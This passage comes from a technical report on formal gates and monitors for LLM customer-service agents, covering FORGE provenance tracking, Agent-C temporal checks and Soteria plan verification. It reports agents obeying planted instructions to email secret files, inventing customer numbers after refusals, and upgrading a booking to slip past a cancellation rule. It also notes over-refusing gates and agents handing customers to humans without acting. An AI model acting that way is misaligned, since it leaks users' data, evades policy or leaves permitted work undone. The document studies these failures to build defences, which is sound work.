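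Wrong refusals have to be counted separately for each rule. Reddy and colleagues compared every refusal with the benchmark's reference solution. Their cancellation gate blocked 161 calls, all correctly. Their baggage gate blocked 42, but 40 of those were calls in the reference solution. The overall success rate still rose by 12 points, so nobody would have noticed the faulty gate from that figure alone.

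Evaluating formal rules adds very little delay. Yu and colleagues measured three millionths of a second per decision. A language model adds seconds, and a person may add minutes, so the number of calls a gate holds for approval is also worth recording.

Evaluations should measure task success over repeated trials, since an agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. In Reddy and colleagues' tests, only 8 percent of tasks passed all five trials without the gates, compared with 26 percent with them.

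A fair test also needs plenty of tasks in which the right answer is to change the database. When Yu and colleagues repeated the airline test with a second agent model, the gate let through only 28 changes in 250 runs, yet 46.8 percent of the runs passed, about twice as many as without the gate. At least 89 of those 117 successful runs therefore made no change to the database, and they would also have passed with a gate that refused every change.

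## Checking what several permitted actions add up to

A gate that checks calls one at a time can approve every call and still let the agent do something the organization forbids. Suppose `support-bot` may read customer files, because it handles complaints, and may send email outside the company, because it writes to couriers. The shop forbids sending the contents of a customer file outside. If the agent reads a file and pastes its contents into an email to a courier, the policy allows both the read and the email. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, but `support-bot` needs both to do its job.

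The same thing happens with amounts. The repaired refund policy allows a refund of 400 dollars for damaged goods because the limit is 500. If the agent refunds 400 dollars four times on one order, the policy allows each refund and the customer receives 1,600 dollars. An engineer who splits a Terraform change into two plans gets past the scoring policy in the same way.

The offending call looks just like a harmless one when taken alone, so the check has to keep some information about earlier calls. The email check needs a record of where the data came from, and the refund check needs a running total of what the shop has already paid.

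### A running total

The refund is the easier case, because one number sums up the relevant history. A program outside the model can keep this number, and the gate can pass it to the policy engine as a further fact. Cedar can add whole numbers, so the rule might read:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"refund", resource)
unless { context.refunded + context.input.amount <= 500 };
```

Here `context.refunded` is the amount already refunded on the order. The first refund passes because 0 + 400 is within the limit of 500, but the second fails because 400 + 400 is 800, which exceeds it.

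A solver can analyze this rule like any other, by treating both numbers as unknown and proving that no allowed refund brings the total above 500. The total starts at zero and grows only through allowed refunds, so it never exceeds 500. The solver examines a single call, but the conclusion covers every sequence of calls, provided the total is correct.

If the program updates the total only after a refund has gone through, two agents that each request 400 dollars at the same moment will both be checked against a total of zero, and both will pass. The program should therefore add the amount to the total before the refund runs and subtract it if the refund fails. The managers also have to decide what the limit applies to, because a total per order doesn't limit the combined refunds to a customer who complains about four orders.

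### Chains of permissions in the cloud

Cloud engineers met this problem before anyone deployed AI agents. Zelkova determines what one policy allows, but some permitted actions change permissions. In *Cloud Resource Protection via Automated Security Property Reasoning* (2024), Xu, Guo and colleagues give an example with three roles. R1 may take on R2's permissions, R2 may take on R3's, and R3 may attach new policies to R1. Together, these permissions let whoever holds R1 act as R3 and make R1 an administrator. This privilege escalation arises from the relations between the roles, so analyzing each policy alone doesn't reveal it.

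Amazon's tool, Security Invariants, looks for such chains as follows:

1. A scanner records the current state of the resources in a set of accounts.
2. The tool turns this record into a graph. The nodes are resources and their attributes, and the edges are relations such as "can take on the permissions of" or "stores its logs in".
3. Where a relation depends on an access policy, Zelkova determines whether the edge exists.
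4. Apache Jena, an open-source reasoning program, runs queries over the graph to find violations of the security rules.

The solver answers many small questions about policies, and the graph queries combine the answers. In the example, Zelkova would supply the three edges, and a query could then look for a role with a path back to the right to edit that role.

AWS runs the tool on new services before launch. Xu and colleagues sampled 690 runs from one day and found that the time grew roughly in proportion to the number of resources. Of the twelve runs they describe in detail, the quickest took five minutes for 1,400 resources and the slowest took about twelve hours for 457,370. Across the whole sample, service owners marked 7 percent of the findings as not useful. In most of these cases other safeguards already covered the risk, and only 0.1 percent of all findings were errors by the tool.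 These figures show that false alarms are rare, but they don't measure how many risks the tool misses. The paper also doesn't report how many findings were chains rather than simpler problems such as missing encryption.

An agent's gate needs a different graph from the cloud graph, which shows what could happen under the current permissions. A graph of that kind for `support-bot` would show a possible leak from the start, because the agent may both read files and send email. To let the agent keep both permissions, the gate has to track what has already happened.

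### Tracking where data came from

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues built such a gate. They presented it as PCAS in *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (February 2026) and later renamed it FORGE. It records every message, tool call and tool result as an event in a graph, and links each event to the earlier ones it may depend on. A tool result depends on the call that produced it, and a message from the model depends on every message in the history the model received.

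The rules are in a language derived from Datalog, the query language on which Rego also builds. A rule for the shop could look like this, with `:-` meaning "if":

```
CustomerData(e) :- ToolResult(e, "read_customer_file").
CustomerData(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), CustomerData(d).
Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), CustomerData(a).
```

The first line labels the result of reading a customer file. The second passes the label on to every event that depends on a labeled one, through chains of any length. The third denies any action that sends something outside and carries the label. Take a conversation with five events:

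| Event | What happens | Depends directly on | Labeled as customer data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | a customer asks where her parcel is | nothing | no |
| e2 | the agent calls `read_customer_file` | e1 | no |
| e3 | the tool returns the file | e2 | yes, by the first line |
| e4 | the model writes an email to the courier | e1, e2, e3 | yes, through e3 |
| e5 | the agent calls `send_email` with the courier's address | e4 | yes, through e4 |

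Event e5 is an external send with the label, so FORGE blocks it. The rule doesn't depend on the email's wording, so FORGE would still block the email if the agent summarized the file or translated it into French. An email to the shop's own warehouse would pass, because the third line covers only external sends. If the agent had emailed the courier before reading the file, that email would pass too, because it wouldn't depend on e3.

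FORGE's monitor holds each call until the graph contains everything the call depends on, then evaluates the rules. The guarantee depends on the monitor intercepting every relevant action and the graph accurately recording the relevant events and dependencies. If `support-bot` saves a customer file in a shared note and the graph doesn't link the note to a later session that reads it, the file's label doesn't carry over to that session.

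### What the monitor changed

Palumbo and colleagues compared agents with and without the monitor in several case studies, three of which are in this table:

| Case study | Trials with and without the monitor | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| planted instructions to email secret files | 5 for each setup | 5 leaks | no leaks, in any of three setups |
| five agents researching drug safety | 15 each (3 questions, 5 trials) | 40 unapproved database queries | none |
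| airline customer service | 600 each (50 tasks, 3 models, 4 trials) | 74.7% of trials succeed | 81.5% |
| retail customer service | 1,368 each (114 tasks, 3 models, 4 trials) | 86.3% of trials succeed | 87.4% |

In the first study, the agent without the monitor obeyed the attacker despite instructions not to leak anything. With the monitor, it still completed the harmless version of the task in all five trials of each setup. Five trials is a small sample, but the monitor blocks actions based on the rules and the graph, not on the model's judgment.

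The drug-safety study shows why the events form a graph rather than a chronological list. Each agent that queries the drug database needs an approval in its own session. In a list, one agent's approval could appear just before another agent's query and seem to cover it. The graph contains no path between that approval and the query, so the rule isn't satisfied. The agents reached the correct answer in every trial, with and without the monitor.

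The customer-service tasks come from τ²-bench. The monitor blocked at least one call in 199 of the 1,968 trials, and its median decision time was below a millisecond. The change in success rate varied by model. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.2's rose from 63.0 to 77.5 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell from 82.5 to 81.0.

These figures measure task success, and an agent can complete a task while violating the policy. In 17 retail trials without the monitor, the agent looked up product information before authenticating the customer, and the benchmark gave 13 of those trials full marks. The abstract of the PCAS version reports that compliance rose from 48 to 93 percent with the monitor and that no monitored run violated the policy, so the compliance figure must count something besides violations.

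FORGE can also keep totals. In a demonstration with a coding agent, it adds up the sizes of all edits since the last passing security scan and blocks further edits once the sum exceeds 1,000 lines. This rule would not work unchanged for refunds, because it compares only earlier edits with the limit. With a $500 limit, it would allow a second $400 refund because the first brought the total to only $400.

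Each refund also needs its own identifier. Datalog treats identical facts as one, so without identifiers, any number of 200-dollar refunds on one order would count as a single refund. FORGE's sum includes only the events that the proposed action depends on, so it could miss a refund that another agent makes in parallel. A shared total in the shop's database is safer.

### Rules about order

Many rules concern only the sequence of calls, such as authenticating a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks such rules with the solver Z3. For the authentication rule, the formula requires that whenever the agent opens an order at time *t*, it looked up a user at an earlier time *t*′, and that this user owns the order.

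Before a call runs, Agent-C appends it to the record of earlier calls and checks whether the record and the rules can be true together. If the agent's first call opens an order, Agent-C rejects it because the rules require an earlier look-up that returned the order's owner. After such a look-up, the same call passes the check.

Other rules require a later action, such as a rule that the agent must close every file it opens. Agent-C allows the call that opens a file, even though the file hasn't been closed yet, because *some* continuation satisfies the rule. When the agent tries to stop, Agent-C adds an end marker that rules out further calls and checks the rule again. If a file is still open, the session ends with an error status, because Agent-C can detect the missing call but can't guarantee that the agent makes it.

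This satisfiability test was too lenient for the airline gate described earlier, where facts about the customer were missing. It works better here because past calls are known and only future calls are unknown. Agent-C also rejects a call if the solver times out.

The check runs while the model is still generating its output. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can go back to the function name in a rejected call and let the model continue from there. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so Agent-C has to prompt their models again. On a small open model, going back used up to 40 percent fewer input tokens than prompting again, and raised success on retail tasks from 36.5 to 42.1 percent.

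Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, with 115 retail and 50 airline tasks and three trials of each. Conformance with Agent-C was 100 percent in every row of this table:

| Model and domain | Conformance without Agent-C | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
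| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

Agent-C appears to enforce the same specifications that the test checks, so its perfect conformance shows that the enforcement works, not that the specifications match the written policy. Part of the gain in task success comes from how success is defined, because an unrestricted agent gets no credit for a task it completed by breaking a rule.

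The researchers also wrote 17 retail tasks in which the user pursues a forbidden goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful action in 29 percent of runs without Agent-C and in none with it. Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

### When every message carries the label

FORGE would block the email to the courier even if it contained nothing from the customer's file. The model had the file in its context when it wrote e4, and there is no record of which source each word came from, so FORGE assumes that the message depends on everything the model received. If a single agent always receives its full history, reading one customer file blocks all outside email for the rest of the session. A simple order rule, "no outside email after reading a customer file", would do the same. The graph is more precise than this rule only if some agent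 or step hasn't received the file.

Palumbo and colleagues measured this drawback on AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, using 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacked runs, each run five times. They used GPT-4o and repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results, which by itself makes attacks less successful.

| Rule | Harmless tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed |
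|---|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| labels on the whole context | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% |
| origin of individual arguments | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% |

The rule with labels on the whole context blocks consequential calls once the agent has read untrusted text. The rule about individual arguments checks, for example, whether a recipient's address comes from the user's request or a trusted record, much like the rule about payment recipients in NOMOS. With this second rule, the agent completes nearly twice as many harmless tasks as with the first, with about the same protection, but still a quarter fewer than without the monitor.

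Checking arguments works for addresses because an agent normally copies them exactly, so a program can find them in the source. It doesn't work for the body of an email, which may paraphrase a file. It also relies on the user being trustworthy, but in the shop the user is a customer, who could ask `support-bot` to send someone else's file to any address. The rule for customer files should therefore compare the recipient with the file's owner.

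A narrower tool can avoid some of the blocking. If a tool returns only the tracking number, `support-bot` doesn't have to read the whole file before writing to the courier, and its context stays free of the label.

Sometimes the answer has to come from private data. In another FORGE demonstration, a manager's agent asks a personal agent whether Alex is free that week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments, so a language model that checks the text rejects it. The personal agent then rewrites the rejected reply without access to the original data, giving only the free and busy times. Palumbo and colleagues warn that the checking model could miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

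Labels can also be uncertain, for instance when a classifier decides whether a document is sensitive. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) translates an agent's record into Datalog and attaches a probability to each basic fact, so that a gate can account for this uncertainty. Someone still has to choose the probability at which the gate blocks a call.

Data can also leave without a tool call. In some of the remaining successful attacks on AgentDojo, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer, which the monitor didn't check. The shop would have to treat every reply to a customer as an external send.

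Even a correct check on the history may stop the agent halfway through a task. By the time the gate blocks the second refund of 400 dollars, the shop has paid the first, and `support-bot` may have promised the customer the full 1,600. To prevent that, the gate would have to check the whole plan before the agent makes its first call.

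## Checking the whole plan before the first call

Soteria, built by He and colleagues, checks an agent's whole plan before any tool runs. A language model writes the plan in a small formal language, and a verifier tries to prove that the plan obeys the organization's specifications whatever the tools return. If the proof fails, the model gets the error message and revises the plan, up to eight times in the main tests. The proof covers all executions of the plan at once, so Soteria is a direct test of whether solvers can analyze a plan the way Zelkova analyzes a policy.

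### Plans as states and guarded transitions

A Soteria plan is a graph whose nodes are states, or stages of the task. Its edges are transitions, each of which makes at most one tool call and leads to another state. A transition can have a guard, a condition on the data collected so far that must be true before the agent may take that transition. He and colleagues call such a graph a guarded transition system. Written this way, the airline plan from the first section has four working states:

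| State | Tool call | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| `LOOKUP` | `resv` = look up the reservation | `CHECK_AGE` |
| `CHECK_AGE` | `hrs` = hours since the booking | `CHECK_RULES` |
| `CHECK_RULES` | none | `DO_CANCEL` if `hrs` ≤ 24, otherwise `NOT_PERMITTED` |
| `DO_CANCEL` | cancel the reservation | `DONE` |

The plan ends in `DONE` if the task is complete, or in `NOT_PERMITTED` if the agent stops because it can't safely continue. The plan variables `resv` and `hrs` have no values yet when the model writes the plan.

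A plan can also leave a step to a language model, such as choosing flights with enough seats. The plan then states a condition that the answer must meet. The verifier assumes the answer will meet this condition, and Soteria tests it when the answer arrives.

### What the contracts contribute

The verifier can't run the tools, so it relies on a contract for each one. The contract has a precondition *P* on the tool's inputs and a postcondition *Q* on its inputs and result. A payment tool's contract might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number.

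For each state *s*, the verifier builds a formula Σ(*s*) that describes all the values the plan variables can have there. A tool call adds the tool's postcondition to the formula, and a guard adds its own condition. If two transitions lead to the same state, the verifier joins their formulas with "or". For the cancellation plan this gives:

```
Σ(CHECK_AGE)   = Q_lookup
Σ(CHECK_RULES) = Q_lookup ∧ Q_hours
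Σ(DO_CANCEL)   = Q_lookup ∧ Q_hours ∧ (hrs ≤ 24)
```

Every call must meet its tool's precondition. For a call to tool *a* with arguments *v*, under guard *g* at state *s*, the verifier has to prove that this implication is valid:

Σ(*s*) ∧ *g* ⇒ *P*<sub>a</sub>(*v*)

This check can reject the four refunds of 400 dollars on one order. Suppose the shop's refund tool takes the total already refunded on the order and the new amount, and returns the new total. Its precondition is total + amount ≤ 500, and its postcondition is new total = total + amount. The first call meets the precondition and brings the total to 400. The second would bring it to 800, so it fails the precondition. The verifier rejects the plan before the customer has been promised or paid anything.

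The plan must also never get stuck. Σ(*s*) has to be satisfiable at every state before the end, and the guards *g*₁ to *g*ₙ that lead out of a state have to cover every case:

Σ(*s*) ⇒ (*g*₁ ∨ … ∨ *g*ₙ)

If the model had written one branch for fewer than 24 hours and another for more than 24, the agent would have no branch to follow for a booking made exactly 24 hours ago. The value `hrs` = 24 would then be a counterexample to the claim that the branches cover every case.

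Requiring Σ(*s*) to be satisfiable exposes branches that can never run. It also guards against contracts that contradict each other, which would let the verifier prove anything.

### The missing check for flown flights

The cancellation plan respects the 24-hour limit and can't get stuck at its branch, but it omits the required check that the customer hasn't flown any part of the trip. He and colleagues write this requirement as a formula over the sequence of calls, where ≺ means "happens before":

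∀*c* : `cancel`. ∃*c*′ : `no_flown`. *c*′ ≺ *c* ∧ *c*′.reservation = *c*.reservation ∧ *c*′.result = true

To check such rules, the verifier keeps a step counter and a log of calls for each tool that a specification mentions. These exist only in the proof. The specification then becomes a statement about the logs, which must be true wherever the plan can end. On the path to `DONE`, counting steps from 0, the logs contain:

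| Log | Original plan | Repaired plan |
|---|---|---|
| `no_flown` | empty | step 1, reservation `rid`, result `ok` |
| `cancel` | step 2, reservation `rid` | step 3, reservation `rid` |

In the original plan, the entry for `cancel` needs a matching entry in an empty log. No tool result can supply one, so the proof fails. Dafny, the program verifier that Soteria uses, reports the error, and Soteria shows the model which specification the plan breaks. The path to `NOT_PERMITTED` causes no problem because it cancels nothing.

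The repair adds a state after the look-up that calls `no_flown` and stores the result in `ok`. The plan also needs a guard that lets it continue only if `ok` is true. Without the guard, `ok` = false would be a counterexample, because the call would show that the customer has already flown and the agent would cancel anyway. With the guard, the check comes before the cancellation, both calls concern the same reservation, and the result is true, so the proof succeeds for every value the other tools might return.

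The same method handles actions that must happen later. In one benchmark, the agent must read every file back after writing it. The verifier rejects any plan with a path that writes a file and ends without reading it back. Agent-C, the gate for rules about order, could detect the missing read only when the agent tried to stop.

### The same implication as for policies

Let Plan(*e*) mean that the plan can produce the execution *e*, and Spec(*e*) that the specifications permit it. The plan is acceptable if Plan(*e*) ⇒ Spec(*e*) is valid. Zelkova proves the same kind of implication when it compares two policies:

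| | Comparing policies | Checking a plan |
|---|---|---|
| What is unknown | one request | the customer's inputs and every tool result |
| Left side | policy X allows the request | the plan can produce the execution |
| Right side | policy Y allows the request | the specifications permit the execution |
| Counterexample | a request | a path through the plan, with tool results |

In this sense, a plan can be queried like a policy, with the specifications as the upper bound. Unlike a request, an execution also includes the order of calls, given by the step counter, and what the tools may return, given by the postconditions.

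The verifier also tracks where data came from by recording which tools contributed to each variable. One specification in the paper requires a refund amount to depend on an earlier look-up of the same reservation. But the record names only the tool, not the individual call. A plan could look up a $100 reservation and a $900 reservation, refund $900 for the first, and still pass, because it looked up the right reservation and the amount came from a look-up. Requiring the amount to equal the price in the matching look-up would prevent this, and the specifications in the airline tests compare values in that way.

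These additions make the proofs harder. Unlike AWS access policies, Soteria's plans may calculate with tool results, but Soteria rejects any plan whose graph contains a cycle, so every path ends after a known number of steps. As *Schwarz* (2026) explains, general program verifiers can handle loops if they are given an invariant, a property that holds before and after each repetition. A language model that writes a new plan for each customer would have to supply an invariant each time.

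Dafny may also fail to finish within its time limit, which was ten seconds per state in the tests. If the model runs out of attempts, Soteria continues with the plan for which it has proved the most and warns the agent about the specifications it couldn't prove. This is more lenient than treating "unknown" as a refusal, and is safe only if something else checks the calls.

### Building plans from smaller ones

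A customer may want to cancel a trip, get a refund and book another flight. To keep the plans short, He and colleagues prepare a sub-plan for each standard procedure and verify it once. Each sub-plan has a contract, so a larger plan can call it like a tool, and the verifier uses the contract instead of checking the sub-plan's steps.

On the airline tasks, this lowered the median plan from 11 states to 8. With sub-plans, the model produced a fully verified plan at 65 of 68 planning turns, compared with 38 of 60 without them. The share of turns where the first attempt passed rose from 23.3 to 48.5 percent. Without sub-plans, the model kept writing plans that broke a specification, and fixing such a plan requires redesigning it. Most of the remaining failures with sub-plans were syntax errors in the plan, which the model could correct from the error message.

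However, a contract can omit something that matters to the larger plan. Suppose `support-bot` has a refund sub-plan that never pays more than 500 dollars, and the sub-plan's contract guarantees only that the customer has received a refund or an explanation. A plan that calls this sub-plan four times could pass verification and pay out 1,600 dollars on one order. The verifier can add up the refunds only if the contract also states the new refund total.

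### Running a verified plan

A proof about a plan is useful only if the agent follows the plan. Soteria has two modes for this. In strict mode, the agent can make only the calls that the plan allows at the current state. In an example from the paper, the agent tries to cancel a booking right after the look-up. Soteria blocks the call because the next step is to check for flown flights, and the agent then makes that check. The booking is 12 hours old, so the agent can cancel it.

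Strict mode resembles Terraform's practice of applying exactly the plan somebody approved. It runs only fully verified plans and needs no further check on specifications. But if the customer also asks the agent to look up a second reservation, strict mode blocks the lookup, even though it's harmless, because it isn't in the plan.

The tests used the other mode, in which the agent sees the plan as a flowchart that shrinks as results arrive. Once `hrs` turns out to be 26, for instance, the flowchart shows only the refusal branch. The agent may still make other calls, so a run-time monitor checks each one against the tool's precondition and the specifications. The monitor uses no solver because it evaluates the rules on the actual record of calls. If it blocks a call, the agent can look at the flowchart for another way to continue.

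After each call, the monitor ends the task if the result doesn't satisfy the postcondition, because the proof relied on that postcondition. This check catches an unexpected result, but only after the tool has run. It doesn't catch an effect that the contract omits, such as an email that the refund tool sends to the customer.

### Results on 207 tasks

He and colleagues tested Soteria on the 50 airline and 114 retail tasks of τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, and on 43 tasks from Toolathlon, which involve long procedures with files, documents and a command line. They used four models and compared Soteria with an unprotected agent, a language model that judged each call, and two rule-based monitors. A task counts as a success only if the agent completes it without breaking a specification. The table gives the best competing result for each model, followed by Soteria's:

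| Model | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

The improvement ranges from 4.7 to 43.9 percentage points. Soteria had no violations in any of the twelve combinations, while the other methods reached at most 93 percent conformance.

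On Toolathlon, whether Soteria improved the results depends on whether a task completed with a violation counts as a success. The unprotected Opus agent completed 13 of the 43 tasks, but only 5 of them without a violation. With Soteria it completed 8, all without a violation. Many of the violations on this benchmark were omissions, such as not reading a file back, so an organization that cares mainly about the finished file might prefer the unprotected agent.

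The gain on the retail tasks doesn't depend on whether runs with violations count as completed. When they do count, Opus completed 53.5 percent of the tasks without protection and 90.4 percent with Soteria. The unprotected agent often gathered all the information it needed and then transferred the customer to a human. It made the expected change in 57 percent of the tasks that required one, compared with all of them when it had a plan.

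These unprotected agents performed poorly compared with agents in other tests. Palumbo and colleagues' agents, which used different models, completed 86.3 percent of trials on the same 114 retail tasks without a monitor. The tests by He and colleagues used low reasoning effort where possible, and the same model played both the agent and the customer. A plan can add much less to the completion rate of an agent that already completes 86 percent of trials.

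The results also come from one attempt per task. In five repeated runs on the airline tasks, with GPT-5.4-mini and only three retries for the planner, Soteria's success rate averaged 50.8 percent, compared with 48.0 percent for AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors. The confidence intervals overlap. Soteria again had no violations, while AgentSpec averaged 4.4 per run.

Planning makes conversations more expensive because Soteria writes a new plan each time the customer replies. The average airline task with Opus cost 80 cents instead of 32, and with GPT-5.4-mini the cost quadrupled to 12.5 cents. A Toolathlon task needs only one plan, and Soteria cut the cost with Opus from 97 cents to 43.

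### How much the plan check contributed

To separate the effects of the system's parts, He and colleagues added them one at a time on the airline tasks. The first row below comes from their main comparison.

| Configuration | Violations, GPT-5.4-mini | Success | Violations, Gemini 3 Flash | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no plan | 29 | 34% | 25 | 28% |
| unverified plan | 13 | 44% | 27 | 32% |
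| with plan verification | 10 | 46% | 24 | 32% |
| with sub-plans as well | 12 | 50% | 22 | 38% |
| with the run-time monitor as well | 0 | 60% | 0 | 62% |

Plan verification removed only three violations for each model, a reduction that could be due to chance in a single run of 50 tasks. The monitor removed all the remaining violations.

The remaining violations probably came more from the agent departing from its plan, which this mode allows, than from unverified plans. With sub-plans, GPT-5.4-mini produced verified plans in 65 of 68 turns, yet 12 violations remained.

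The verifier may also miss violations that span more than one plan, because Soteria makes a new plan at every turn of the conversation and the verifier starts each check with empty logs. One airline rule requires an agent that has looked up a reservation to check for flown flights before it transfers the customer to a human. If the agent looks up the reservation in one turn and plans only a transfer in the next, the second plan passes verification because it contains no look-up, even though the conversation as a whole breaks the rule. The monitor would detect the violation because it keeps the full record.

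The experiment has no configuration with the monitor alone, or with the monitor and an unverified plan, so it can't show whether plan verification is needed for the high success rates. The verified plan may help the agent recover after a refusal, as He and colleagues argue, but an unverified plan might help just as much, or the monitor's explanations might be enough. The monitor changed how many tasks Gemini completed without a violation, but the share it completed overall stayed at 62 percent.

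AgentSpec comes closest to a test of monitoring alone, since He and colleagues translated their specifications into its rules. It still left 8 violations with GPT-5.4-mini and 14 with Gemini, so it evidently didn't enforce everything that Soteria's monitor does. Agent-C reached full conformance on similar tasks without any plan. Verifying a plan beforehand therefore isn't necessary for full conformance, and its likely benefit is helping agents finish their tasks.

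Independent evidence gives some reason to expect this benefit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, emphasizes an experiment in which a gate blocked up to 94 percent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safely and correctly. After a refusal, they kept trying other forbidden routes, such as inventing customer numbers. A plan with a permitted route might have helped them. However, the experiment used two open models, nobody has repeated it, and the survey rates its evidence "Very Low", the lowest rating, as it does for seven of the field's nine main claims.

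A trial in strict mode would measure plan verification more directly, because the agent couldn't leave the verified plan and no monitor would check the specifications.

### What "no violations" covers

The researchers counted violations using the same specifications that the monitor enforces. As with Agent-C, a count of zero therefore doesn't show that the agents obeyed the airline's written policy.

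A language model drafted the specifications, and people checked them against the policy clause by clause. This took a few hours for each benchmark and produced 24 formulas for the airline, 33 for retail and 41 for Toolathlon. While auditing the results, He and colleagues also corrected faulty formulas and added missing ones, so the set may fit these tasks better than it would fit new ones.

The published airline formulas still differ from the policy in several places:

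- A customer with travel insurance may cancel only for a reason that the insurance covers. The formula accepts any cancellation with insurance.
- Compensation is 100 dollars per passenger for a cancelled flight and 50 for a delayed one. The formula accepts either amount in both cases.
- The customer must agree before the agent changes anything. None of the 57 airline and retail formulas covers this, because they refer only to tool calls and their results. In Yu and colleagues' tests, this rule caused most of the gate's refusals.

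A plan that pays 100 dollars per passenger for a delay could thus pass verification, pass the monitor and count as conforming.

Verifying the whole plan doesn't expose a harmful combination of permitted steps unless a specification describes that combination. In one recorded run, a customer wanted to cancel two reservations, and the unprotected agent upgraded one of them to business class so that it would qualify. He and colleagues call this a workaround that the policy doesn't permit. The run counted as a violation because the agent also skipped the check for flown flights, but none of the 24 formulas forbids the workaround itself. If the agent paid for the upgrade properly, looked up the reservation again and checked for flown flights, it could cancel without breaking any of them.

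### Longer plans and other methods

Soteria's airline plans were short, with a median of eight states. Dantas and colleagues report that systems that verify agents' plans have so far handled 5 to 30 actions, while a software engineering task can take more than 100. Several of these systems use model checking, which searches the states a system can reach for one that breaks a rule. The number of states can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. Soteria joins the formulas where branches meet instead of listing every path separately, but its solver may still have to work through many combinations of branches.

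Simpler rules make it practical to check larger graphs. *Agentproof* (2026) checks workflows whose steps developers have fixed in advance. It turns each rule into a small finite-state machine, then explores every reachable combination of a workflow step and a machine state. A workflow with 1,000 steps and a rule with four states have at most 4,000 combinations. According to Dantas and colleagues, the check takes less than a second for graphs of up to 5,000 nodes, and 55 percent of the 18 workflows tested failed a rule about human approval. The rules can refer only to a few labels, such as the tool's name and the type of action. They can require a check for flown flights before a cancellation, but they aren't suited to verifying that both calls concern the same reservation.

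Other systems differ in what they verify. VeriPlan uses a model checker on step-by-step plans without branches, and a study with 12 users found that it improved their plans. VeriGuard proves properties of a policy program before the agent starts, then uses that program as a run-time monitor. *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025) uses a language model to translate plans from English into a form that a model checker can process. The survey reports that this method classified plans well but that nobody verified the meaning of the translations. Soteria avoids that translation because the model writes the plan directly in the formal language.

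Restricting the plan language can also make one kind of analysis easy. *SPA* (2026) makes every use of data explicit in the plan, so that a program can determine before the first call where information may flow. If a tool fails, the system stops instead of revising the plan. *LACUNA* (2026) has the agent write ordinary program code and runs it only if the compiler accepts it. The compiler can also check information flow. Oracle describes verification of "structured action plans", but its proposed architecture evaluates each operation separately.

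Dantas and colleagues recommend run-time monitoring for agents that plan as they go, and call verification before execution "structurally inapplicable" to them. Soteria is a partial exception, because the model writes a finite plan at each turn and the verifier checks it before the agent acts. *Agents as Software* (2026), a research agenda, presents such checks on tool-use workflows as a goal for the field. But a plan covers only what the model can foresee at the time of writing. If a customer accepts a $400 refund and asks for another in the next message, the first plan was correct, and the verifier can reject the second refund only if it has a record of the first.
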